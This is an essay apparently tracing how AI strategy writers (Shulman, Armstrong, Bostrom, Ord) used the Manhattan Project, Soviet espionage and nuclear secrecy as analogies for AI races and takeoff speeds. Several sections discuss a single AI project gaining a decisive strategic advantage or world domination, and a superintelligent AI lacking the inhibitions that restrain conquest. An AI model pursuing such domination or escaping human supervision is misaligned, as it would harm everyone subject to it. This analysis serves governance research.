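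## The Soviet lag as a measure of an AI lead: Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom

Writers on AI discussed the race for the atomic bomb before they discussed Soviet espionage. They wanted to know how far one AI project could get ahead of its rivals, and they reasoned from the 49-month lag between the Trinity test and the first Soviet test. But espionage had shortened that lag, probably by one to two years.

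### From leaks to spies, 2008 to 2012

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints an online argument from late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether a small team with a self-improving AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. On 16 November, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor in a market pulls ahead. One was "info leaks". The more competitors learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best one, and the smaller its advantage. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that competitors who share values are more likely to share information. Hanson was writing about firms that make lawnmowers and mobile phones, and he did not mention spies or the atomic bomb in his list.

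Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) brought the atomic bomb into AI strategy writing. Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI-risk organisation. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Some people had argued that regulating research that could lead to one would fail, as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had. Shulman says in the abstract that he will explain how the two cases differ. Its nuclear history covers states acquiring bombs but doesn't mention how they got the designs.

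In a 2011 extended abstract for a volume on the idea of a technological singularity, Shulman and Armstrong state that the Soviet test "benefited from extensive espionage and infiltration of the Manhattan Project". They say nothing more about the spies, but they use this remark to make a point about how long a lead lasts.

James Miller, an economist who had contributed to the 2008 debate, discusses espionage in *Singularity Rising* (2012), but not atomic espionage. He argues that an obedient superhuman AI would be far more useful to an army than "mere atomic weapons". He then imagines an American president telling his generals that the CIA is trying to penetrate the Chinese AI programme. The president is not hopeful, because the whole programme consists of twenty software engineers. If Miller is right about the size of such a team, the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to its security, since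 General Groves had to keep the secret among more than 100,000 people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International cooperation AI arms race* cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that the American government is good at technical breakthroughs when it really tries.

### Three differences between a nuclear race and an AI race

Shulman and Armstrong thought that small gaps in AI research could produce very large gaps in military power. They were thinking of a state that launches an "AI Manhattan Project", gets a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and uses it to speed up all its other research. If a new generation of weapons normally takes two years and the AI cuts this to two weeks, a rival six months behind would be about thirteen generations behind in weapons. They thought a gap of this size was much more likely than any single generation of weapons to let the leader safely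 disarm a nuclear power. By contrast, a state that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

They also expected accidents to be a greater danger during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everybody, but their informal calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable. The formal analysis followed in 1946, after the tests. Because the scientists thought the risk was tiny, the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe. With AI, leaders might face that choice. More computing power would speed up an AI's work but leave people unable to supervise it, and the states least worried about the danger would tend to take the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013)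 later modelled this trade-off mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, specialised plants, which inspectors can look for, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers. States could punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish. So states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control.

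They use the history of the bomb to ask whether a government could reach an intelligence explosion months or years before anybody else. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. They add that the Soviets had spies and that the British had formally taken part in the Manhattan Project. This help makes the gaps more impressive, because a rival without agents inside the project would have needed longer than the four years the Soviets took.

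That is a fair reading of the dates, but it is hard to reconcile with what Shulman and Armstrong write about verification. The Soviets were delayed mainly by the need to obtain uranium and make plutonium. If AI research does not need such materials and plants, as Shulman and Armstrong believed, then an AI rival with good spies would not face the main obstacle that protected the American lead. In their abstract, they rely on both the gaps between bomb tests and the absence of rare materials in AI research, but do not consider how that absence affects the comparison.

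### Bostrom's table

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the argument furthest in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. To gauge how large a lead might be, he tabulates when various countries first achieved six military or space technologies. These are his dates for the two kinds of nuclear bomb. The question marks are his, and a dash means he lists no bomb.

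| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 |
| Israel | 1979? | ? |
| South Africa | 1979? | — |
| Pakistan | 1998 | — |
| North Korea | 2006 | — |

Bostrom takes the lag between the leader and the nearest follower from the full table. His figures are very approximate: 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person into space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for a missile with several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies.

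The lags depend a good deal on what counts as achieving a technology. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, which would make the lag about nine months, but that bomb used a simpler design that got most of its energy from fission. Bostrom's figure of 36 months fits the test of November 1955, when the Soviets exploded a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one. AI has no agreed first test, so the choice of milestone would matter even more.

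The table also has only six cases, which fall into two groups. In three of the races the follower was at most four months behind, and in the other three it was at least three years behind. No lag is close to the average of about 26 months.

The short lags come from races in which both sides were already working hard on the same thing. When the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, the United States was months away from launching its own. Stalin, however, began his all-out effort to build a fission bomb only after Hiroshima, so the 49-month lag is roughly how long the Soviets took once they seriously tried. For an AI project whose rivals have been competing with it all along, the lags of one to four months are probably a better guide.

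### Whether one project could finish before a rival starts

Bostrom compares these lags with the length of a takeoff, the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond the combined ability of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to weeks, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer.

His argument needs three premises: the leading project is at least some months ahead of the next one, the lead does not disappear before the takeoff begins, and the takeoff is short compared with the lead. If all three hold, the leader completes its takeoff before the follower begins. Bostrom therefore thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time. With a moderate takeoff, one project or several could go through it at once, and with a slow takeoff he expects several to do so.

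Besides using the table, Bostrom defends the first premise by arguing that some projects will have better staff or happen on better ideas. He adds that even a rival that can closely watch the leader may need many months to switch to the leader's approach. This last point is about spying, though Bostrom does not say so. The Soviet case supports it, since Moscow had good information from inside Los Alamos and still took years to use it.

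When Katja Grace's online reading group discussed the chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant was puzzled by the claim and asked why a government that can read its rival's code can't run it at once. Another later answered that the government might need time to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different hardware. Both are reasons for a delay, but not obviously for one of many months.

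Bostrom then points out that two takeoffs can overlap and still leave one project dominant. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader starts six months before the follower. Improvement is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, which Bostrom calls the crossover. The rest of the takeoff takes only three months. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover in month 15.

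To generalize the example, let *L* be the lead, *T* the length of the takeoff and *F* the length of its final phase, after the crossover. The leader finishes at time *T*, and the follower reaches the crossover at time *L* + *T* − *F*. The leader therefore finishes before the follower reaches the crossover whenever *L* is greater than *F*, so a project does not need a lead longer than the whole takeoff. In Bostrom's example, any lead of more than three months would be enough.

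He writes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. This follows from the timing only if an AI at the end of its takeoff can use the months available to stop a rival whose AI is already at human level or beyond.

### The 49 months set against a takeoff

The table below treats the Soviet lag as an AI lead. The middle column uses the actual lag of 49 months. The last column adds the one to two years that the spies probably saved, for a lag of 61 to 73 months. Each entry shows how far along the follower is when the leader finishes.

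| Length of takeoff | Lag of 49 months, with spies | Lag of 61 to 73 months, without spies |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Over 48 months from starting | Over 60 to 72 months from starting |
| Six months | 43 months from starting | 55 to 67 months from starting |
| One year | 37 months from starting | 49 to 61 months from starting |
| Five years | 11 months into its own takeoff | 1 to 13 months from starting |
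| Ten years | 71 months into its own takeoff | 47 to 59 months into its own takeoff |

Spies affect whether the leader's and follower's takeoffs overlap only if a takeoff lasts about four to six years. If it is shorter, the leader finishes before the follower starts, even when the follower has spies as successful as Fuchs and Hall, and if it is longer, the two overlap even when the leader keeps every secret.

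Bostrom's own model of an intelligence explosion gives a similar result. Before the crossover, in this model, people improve the AI at a rate that doubles its ability every 18 months. Afterwards the AI adds its own effort to theirs, and its ability *I* grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

where *c* is the constant effort of the people. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after about 18 months the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and no real system could follow the equation for long, because it leads to infinite ability at 18 months.

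Suppose a follower goes through the same growth 49 months later. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is at about 0.3 times the crossover level. Without spies it would be at 0.12 to 0.19 times. Either way, the leader is thousands of times more capable. With a lag of six months, the follower would be at 3.8 times the crossover level. With a lag of one month, it would be at about 25 times, and the leader would still be 40 times more capable. If AI grew like this, good spies would do little for a follower unless they could almost eliminate the lag.

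They might be able to do that if the lag was short to begin with. Soviet spies cut the lag by between a fifth and a third. A six-month AI lead cut by the same share would still be four to five months, which is longer than the final three months in Bostrom's example. But if AI spies saved a rival a full year, as the atomic spies may have done, they would wipe out a six-month lead. The share is the better guide if the rival still has to do most of the work itself after the theft; otherwise, the year is. The table of technology races doesn't show which applies to AI, because most of the work that remained in the Soviet case was mining and construction.

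Bostrom recognizes this weakness and suggests that mathematical inventions, which need no new physical plant, may be closer to AI, citing two from cryptography. Academic researchers discovered the Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1976 and the RSA encryption scheme in 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret. The lags are again a few years, although nobody had stolen anything. But the academics did not know they were behind, and no event like Hiroshima had shown them that a solution existed, so the case is a poor guide to what a determined rival would do.

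### Secrecy and the size of the project

*Superintelligence* covers the atomic spies in a single general sentence. Bostrom writes that in many of his six races the follower benefited from espionage and published information. He adds that merely showing an invention to be possible encourages others, and that fear of falling behind makes them work harder. He names no atomic spy in the chapter and does not estimate how much longer the 49-month Soviet lag would have been without them.

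He says more about how a leader might keep its secrets. He argues that imitation normally helps followers, but that a follower too far behind may not understand what the leader is doing. The Soviet reactor counts against this, because a small group of good physicists needed only a hint from the far larger Allied project to find the right design.

Bostrom also thinks that an AI system could keep secrets better than an organisation of people. Its parts would all have the same goals, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. A project staffed by copies of one loyal AI would have no spy like Fuchs. But Bostrom accepts that a project will have the usual trouble keeping trade secrets while people still run it, and that is when a rival would most want to steal from it.

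How much secrecy is possible also depends on the speed of the takeoff. A slow takeoff would leave plenty of time for the news to get out. Knowledge of a moderate one might stay within a small group of insiders, as in a covert military programme, and a fast one would be over before anybody could react. Bostrom expects states to try to get hold of foreign projects by espionage, theft, kidnapping or bribery, among other means. A member of a joint international project could also pass shared ideas to a secret programme of its own.

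To show that even allies do not automatically trust each other, Bostrom mentions that the United States concealed the bomb project from the Soviet Union while sharing it with Britain and Canada. He doesn't mention that the concealment failed, or that Fuchs came to the project through Britain, an ally the United States did trust.

Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds a system from the size of the group that controls it. In the Manhattan Project, the scientists and engineers answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. An AI project might need far fewer builders, and he does not rule out a lone hacker. He wrote that AI research required only a personal computer, but the largest models now depend on big data centres. In this respect, AI has become more like the bomb than he expected.

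### The monopoly that the United States did not use

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States had the lead that Bostrom's argument requires. It had finished its bomb before the Soviet Union had seriously begun work on one, but it did not come to dominate the world.

Bostrom treats this as a "vaguely analogous" case. He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. To try to make the monopoly permanent, it could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear industry, an approach that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both supported at the time. It could also have traded its bombs for an international authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building any. The American government tried a version of this bargain in 1946, and Stalin rejected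 it.

It is doubtful that the harder course would have worked, and Grace's readers argued about it. One thought that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviets were off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. This reader added that it had good air defences, that no missile yet existed that could get past them, and that an attack might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second argument is more convincing. The 49 months are the time between the first American and Soviet tests, and a country that has tested a bomb may still need years to build enough bombs, and enough aircraft to deliver them, to defeat a large power.

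The Americans also did not know how long their monopoly would last. War on the Rocks notes that their intelligence services gave no warning that it was about to end. A government that expects to stay ahead for years has little reason to take a terrible risk now. An AI developer could misjudge its lead in the same way.

Bostrom explains the restraint mainly by the almost unthinkable moral and human toll of conquest by nuclear war and by how people make decisions. States rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of more. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions. A country with a great enough technological lead might also be able to disarm all the others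 without killing anybody, which would make a first strike much more tempting.

This reply may be right, but it changes the basis of the argument. The history of the bomb shows that one great power can lead another by four years, even when the follower has excellent spies. That lead did not bring domination, so Bostrom's claim that an AI lead would do so has to rest on the special nature of AI, about which the bomb offers no evidence.

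Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made much the same point in a note that Grace published with her summary of the chapter. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, so others normally overtake it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that the project would have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that governments would more likely seize its assets.

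### Measuring the lag between AI systems

Grace suggested investigating how far apart modern software projects usually are, and why. Bostrom had found few clear cases. Companies release software in instalments, and competing products often do different things, so it is hard to say when one caught up with another.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models, have partly solved this. Anyone can record when one company's model first reaches a certain score and when a rival's model matches it. This lag differs from the interval between two bomb tests in a way that matters for Bostrom's argument. A company that is some months behind in AI still has the kind of model the leader had some months ago, which may be nearly as good as the leader's current one, whereas a country without a bomb in 1948 had nothing comparable. Shulman and Armstrong thought that one generation of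 technology would rarely give a decisive advantage over the generation just before it. A lag of a few months therefore becomes dangerous only if progress speeds up so much that many generations fit into it.

Benchmarks also date only the models that companies let others test, while the lead that matters in a takeoff is between the systems inside the laboratories, which outsiders may know little about. The Soviets tried to hide their test too, but it left traces in the air. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the following days and weeks, although some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the monopoly was over. It contrasts this with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models recently caught many Americans by surprise.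 A laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself leaves no such airborne traces for a rival to collect.

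## Two studies of atomic secrecy: Szilard's censorship and the plan for international control

A laboratory that withholds its results can still leave evidence of its work, such as the missing names that alerted Soviet physicists to an American bomb project in 1940. American physicists had chosen to withhold their results, largely at the urging of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

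Two studies written with AI in mind examine the benefits and harms of atomic secrecy. Katja Grace wrote *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Shulman's former institute was later named. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently checked them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, focus on the years after Hiroshima, when the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international body.

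### Szilard's patent

Szilard interested people who worry about AI because he seemed to have foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and acted on it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his patent on the chain reaction as a possible example of early action against a new kind of danger. He filed it in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Grace found it unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that he achieved neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard mainly wanted attention for the idea, and that a secret patent had to go before military and technical experts, who might then fund research.

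In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes a cool response from the leading British physicists, who disliked secrecy, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the chain reaction, because nobody had yet discovered fission and Szilard was considering the wrong mechanisms. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him. People who warn about AI years ahead face the same difficulty, because without evidence others can't easily tell whether they are right.

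### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938 and published the result almost at once. The idea of a chain reaction was then easy to find. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently, all within about a week. But nobody knew how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases. A chain reaction can keep going only if, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus.

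Szilard asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep quiet about fission. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard explains in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

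Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing and had sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that the majority disagreed and asked the journal to hold the papers. Szilard and his friends then worked out a scheme, and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers.

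The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team needed to publish first to win money for work on nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. As far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group were behind the scheme, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also thought, as Bohr and Fermi did, that copies circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And they believed, because of an inaccurate American press release, that the Washington group had already announced the important result.

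On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and within about a week there was a secret German meeting on fission. Grace concludes that the French paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart claims only that it set off official research on nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Weart's version is more convincing, because in April 1939 nobody had worked out a bomb that could be built.

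The French thought physicists everywhere were working on the problem, but according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was ready to wait. An agreement was therefore more practical than the French could have known, although other physicists would presumably have counted the neutrons before long.

### The papers that stayed secret

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists kept publishing. President Roosevelt's committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already begun to do so by withholding a paper he had written on reactor design. He had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who did not publish, because they had not yet made their names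 and had the most to lose by keeping silent.

Szilard's most valuable success was keeping a finding about graphite secret. Fermi and a student had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it so low that graphite would work as the moderator in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had let the 1939 papers go to print, also asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did. Later that year German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They then depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

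Weart thinks that if Fermi had published his figure for graphite, he might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is possible, but the correct Soviet measurement was in print in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it. They would probably have paid more attention to Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize. Withholding the figure also kept it from allied scientists in Britain, who considered graphite a poor choice until the Americans corrected them.

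The time such a secret gains depends on what the rival already understands. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissile element, plutonium. German scientists had the same idea by July, and British scientists had it early the next year. The Soviets did not have it until their spies reported it in 1943. Turner's silence therefore gained at most two months against Germany, but it may have gained nearly three years against the Soviet Union.

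When two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium in June 1940, colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army when Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

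Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. In practice he may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. It is still fair to judge Szilard by what he could have known, since nobody in 1940 could count on the Germans mismeasuring graphite. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the success that Grace found as limited or ambiguous.

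The silence also alerted the Soviets. If Ord's date of 1940 is right, they noticed it within months of Breit's committee starting work. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. The committee let harmless papers through, but physicists who have moved to secret work have few harmless results to publish. The Soviets gained little from the clue, because their own programme stayed small for years. They could infer that the Americans were working on something important, but not how far they had got.

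Such clues are also easy to misread. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot-Curie's experiments were secret, and he concluded that they were about fission. Joliot-Curie was about to begin work on fission, but Weart could not establish what the telegram referred to.

### Voluntary silence among AI researchers

Szilard's history suggests that researchers can censor themselves without a government forcing them to. But Breit could control publication by persuading a handful of people, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Nobody in AI has that advantage, since researchers can put papers and code online without asking an editor. They also published their main results openly for years, and Zaidi and Dafoe list this openness among the ways AI differs from the bomb.

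AI groups read the same papers and work on the same problems, so several often reach the same idea at about the same time, as the physicists did with the chain reaction. A group therefore gains little by keeping quiet about an obvious next step. It gains more by withholding the result of a difficult or expensive experiment, since a rival who has to repeat it may get it wrong, as the Germans did with graphite.

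In 1939 a physicist who withheld results gave up credit and perhaps funding, whereas an AI company can profit from silence. The large AI companies now disclose little about how they build their best models. This makes silence easier to obtain, but a company will tend to withhold what is valuable rather than what is dangerous, and it may also withhold evidence that its own product is unsafe. But a rival can infer less from a company's silence when the company has commercial reasons to keep quiet anyway.

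Most of the physicists who agreed to Szilard's scheme also shared a fear of Hitler, and the censorship became complete only when Germany was overrunning France. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies and countries and disagree about how dangerous their work is. Even among people who trust each other, a scheme like Szilard's is vulnerable to spies. He wanted to share results with laboratories in friendly countries, and Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May all worked in such laboratories.

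### The plan for an international authority

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted governments to give it up. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer drafted much of its report, which appeared in March.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would also do its own weapons research, to understand what it was guarding against. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among countries,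 so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own plants and material in stages.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made it harsher. He left mining to private companies, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the great powers' right to veto that punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets before the United States gave up anything, and the Americans could have withdrawn once they had the information.

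In June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, while keeping the veto. At the time only the United States had any atomic weapons. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

### How secrecy narrowed the debate in Washington

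Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy made American decisions worse, and their evidence is good. Much of it concerns General Groves, who controlled what other officials could know. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They and Szilard thought the Soviets could find enough uranium, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Groves forecast that catching up would take longer, partly because he had secretly bought ore, and he could answer critics by pointing out that they did not know the facts. Truman believed him, so the Americans negotiated in 1946 as if they had plenty of time.

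Secrecy confused the armed forces too. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs, including 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report is a small example of how open criticism can expose a plan's weaknesses. The report relied heavily on denaturing, although it acknowledged that the method was not foolproof. Other scientists pointed out the weakness soon after the report became public. A larger group might have done so before the committee built its plan around denaturing.

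Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that secrecy is often "antithetical to cooperation and trust". The evidence for this is weaker because, by their own account, any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors, and few powerful Americans wanted to give up the bombs they had. Even better-informed officials in Washington would probably not have obtained an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can sometimes help rivals cooperate, because it lets leaders make offers that their own public would punish. They give President Nixon's approach to China as an example.

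### The spy news of February 1946

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Nunn May, whom Gouzenko had identified, belonged to the Canadian network. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a major drop in support for international control among the public and officials. Truman stopped backing civilian control of atomic energy at home. Even scientists became more cautious, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate the staff at Oak Ridge.

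The public reacted strongly partly because it believed in a single "atomic secret" that one spy could give away. In a poll of September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret with other countries, though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Scientists explained repeatedly that the basic science was public and that a bomb also required industry and skill, but they convinced few people.

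Groves may have leaked the story himself, although other suspects include the FBI and the Justice Department. The news strengthened the case for military control of atomic energy, which Groves favoured, and he later said that the spying had not mattered much. Exposing a spy can therefore have a political effect much greater than the damage the spy has done.

It is hard to say how much the news affected the chances of agreement. Within the same few weeks, the Soviet Union missed a deadline on Iran, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington a long telegram arguing against cooperation with Moscow, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Acheson and Lilienthal finished their report after the spy story broke, so the story did not stop the boldest proposal, but it may have encouraged Truman to choose Baruch, whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe cite historians who disagree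 about whether the discovery of Soviet spying changed American policy towards Moscow. The plan would most likely have failed anyway, so the exposure probably somewhat reduced an already small chance of agreement.

The spying may have done as much harm to the bargain as its exposure. Several American proposals offered to share scientific information as a reward for Soviet cooperation. Stalin's scientists already had thousands of pages of it, including the implosion design, so the offer was worth less to him than the Americans supposed. Bush came close to seeing this in September 1945, when he warned Truman that under a closed system the Soviets would probably learn much from American science by espionage, while the Americans would learn little from theirs. He concluded that the United States would lose little by sharing its science openly. But he thought the real secret was how to construct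 and manufacture the bombs, and he did not know that Fuchs had already passed on much of that.

### Agreement between AI rivals

An AI agreement would run into the same conflict between inspection and security. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret programme would also learn enough to help a thief or a saboteur. Zaidi and Dafoe think this problem may have been insurmountable in 1946, and, like Shulman and Armstrong, they expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Private companies do most of the work on AI, the technology is already in use around the world, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has shown the public what to fear.

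Spying would probably damage trust between AI rivals too. Zaidi and Dafoe saw similarities between the events of 1946 and American worries about Chinese cyberespionage. Officials who oppose an agreement could publicise a theft at a convenient moment, as somebody did in February 1946. Rivals will probably keep spying on each other whatever they sign, so an agreement is unlikely to last if exposing one spy is enough to end it.

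Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from Baruch's failure. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* returns to an international monopoly as an option for AI, because there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The history favours the second view, since governments eventually accepted partial measures under the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, but have never accepted a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe claim more modestly that a frightening enough technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy for a time. The events of 1946 show this, although some officials who supported the proposal were never strongly committed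 to it.

### Secrecy rules that outlast their purpose

Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign more important than Szilard's patent or the letter to Roosevelt that Szilard and Einstein arranged, because the campaign led to lasting institutions. He told Grace that individual physicists began by censoring themselves, then the journals did it for them, then civilian government agencies took over, followed by the army. The people who set up the early controls thought they would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war, but the secrets of the bomb became "perpetual".

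This did not happen to every secret. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, Bernstein notes that the discoverers of plutonium wrote up their results for the *Physical Review*, which published the details after the war. But the system for keeping secrets survived and could be applied to new ones.

AI companies could repeat this pattern. A company might begin reviewing its researchers' papers to keep dangerous methods from spreading, and then find the review useful for protecting its profits. Outsiders could not easily tell which purpose the review served, and secrecy would also make it harder for them to understand the company's AI systems.

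Weart offers a counterpoint to Wellerstein's warning, concluding that scientists can censor themselves when the danger is deadly enough and that late secrecy may be far better than none. Fermi's graphite figure is a good example because withholding this single number did little harm, while publishing it could have helped Germany a great deal. The example supports withholding particular results, but not keeping a whole field secret or keeping anything secret forever. Breit told physicists he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and a note acknowledging their public spirit. He set no deadline, and by 1943 the army controlled the secrets.

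## Toby Ord's argument from leaks at Los Alamos to early safety research

Army control of atomic secrets did not stop Fuchs and Hall from passing them to the Soviet Union. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that if even Los Alamos leaked, an AI project cannot count on keeping its lead, so it should not leave safety work until the end.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation, published Ord's study in November 2022, but he had written most or all of it by 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where he worked, reported in its update for July to September 2016 that he was preparing it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in its annual review for that year that he had completed a working draft. The published text gives costs in 2016 dollars and cites nothing later than 2016. The date matters because in 2016 a small team with a few machines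 could still reproduce many leading AI results, whereas by 2022 the largest models needed data centres.

### The argument

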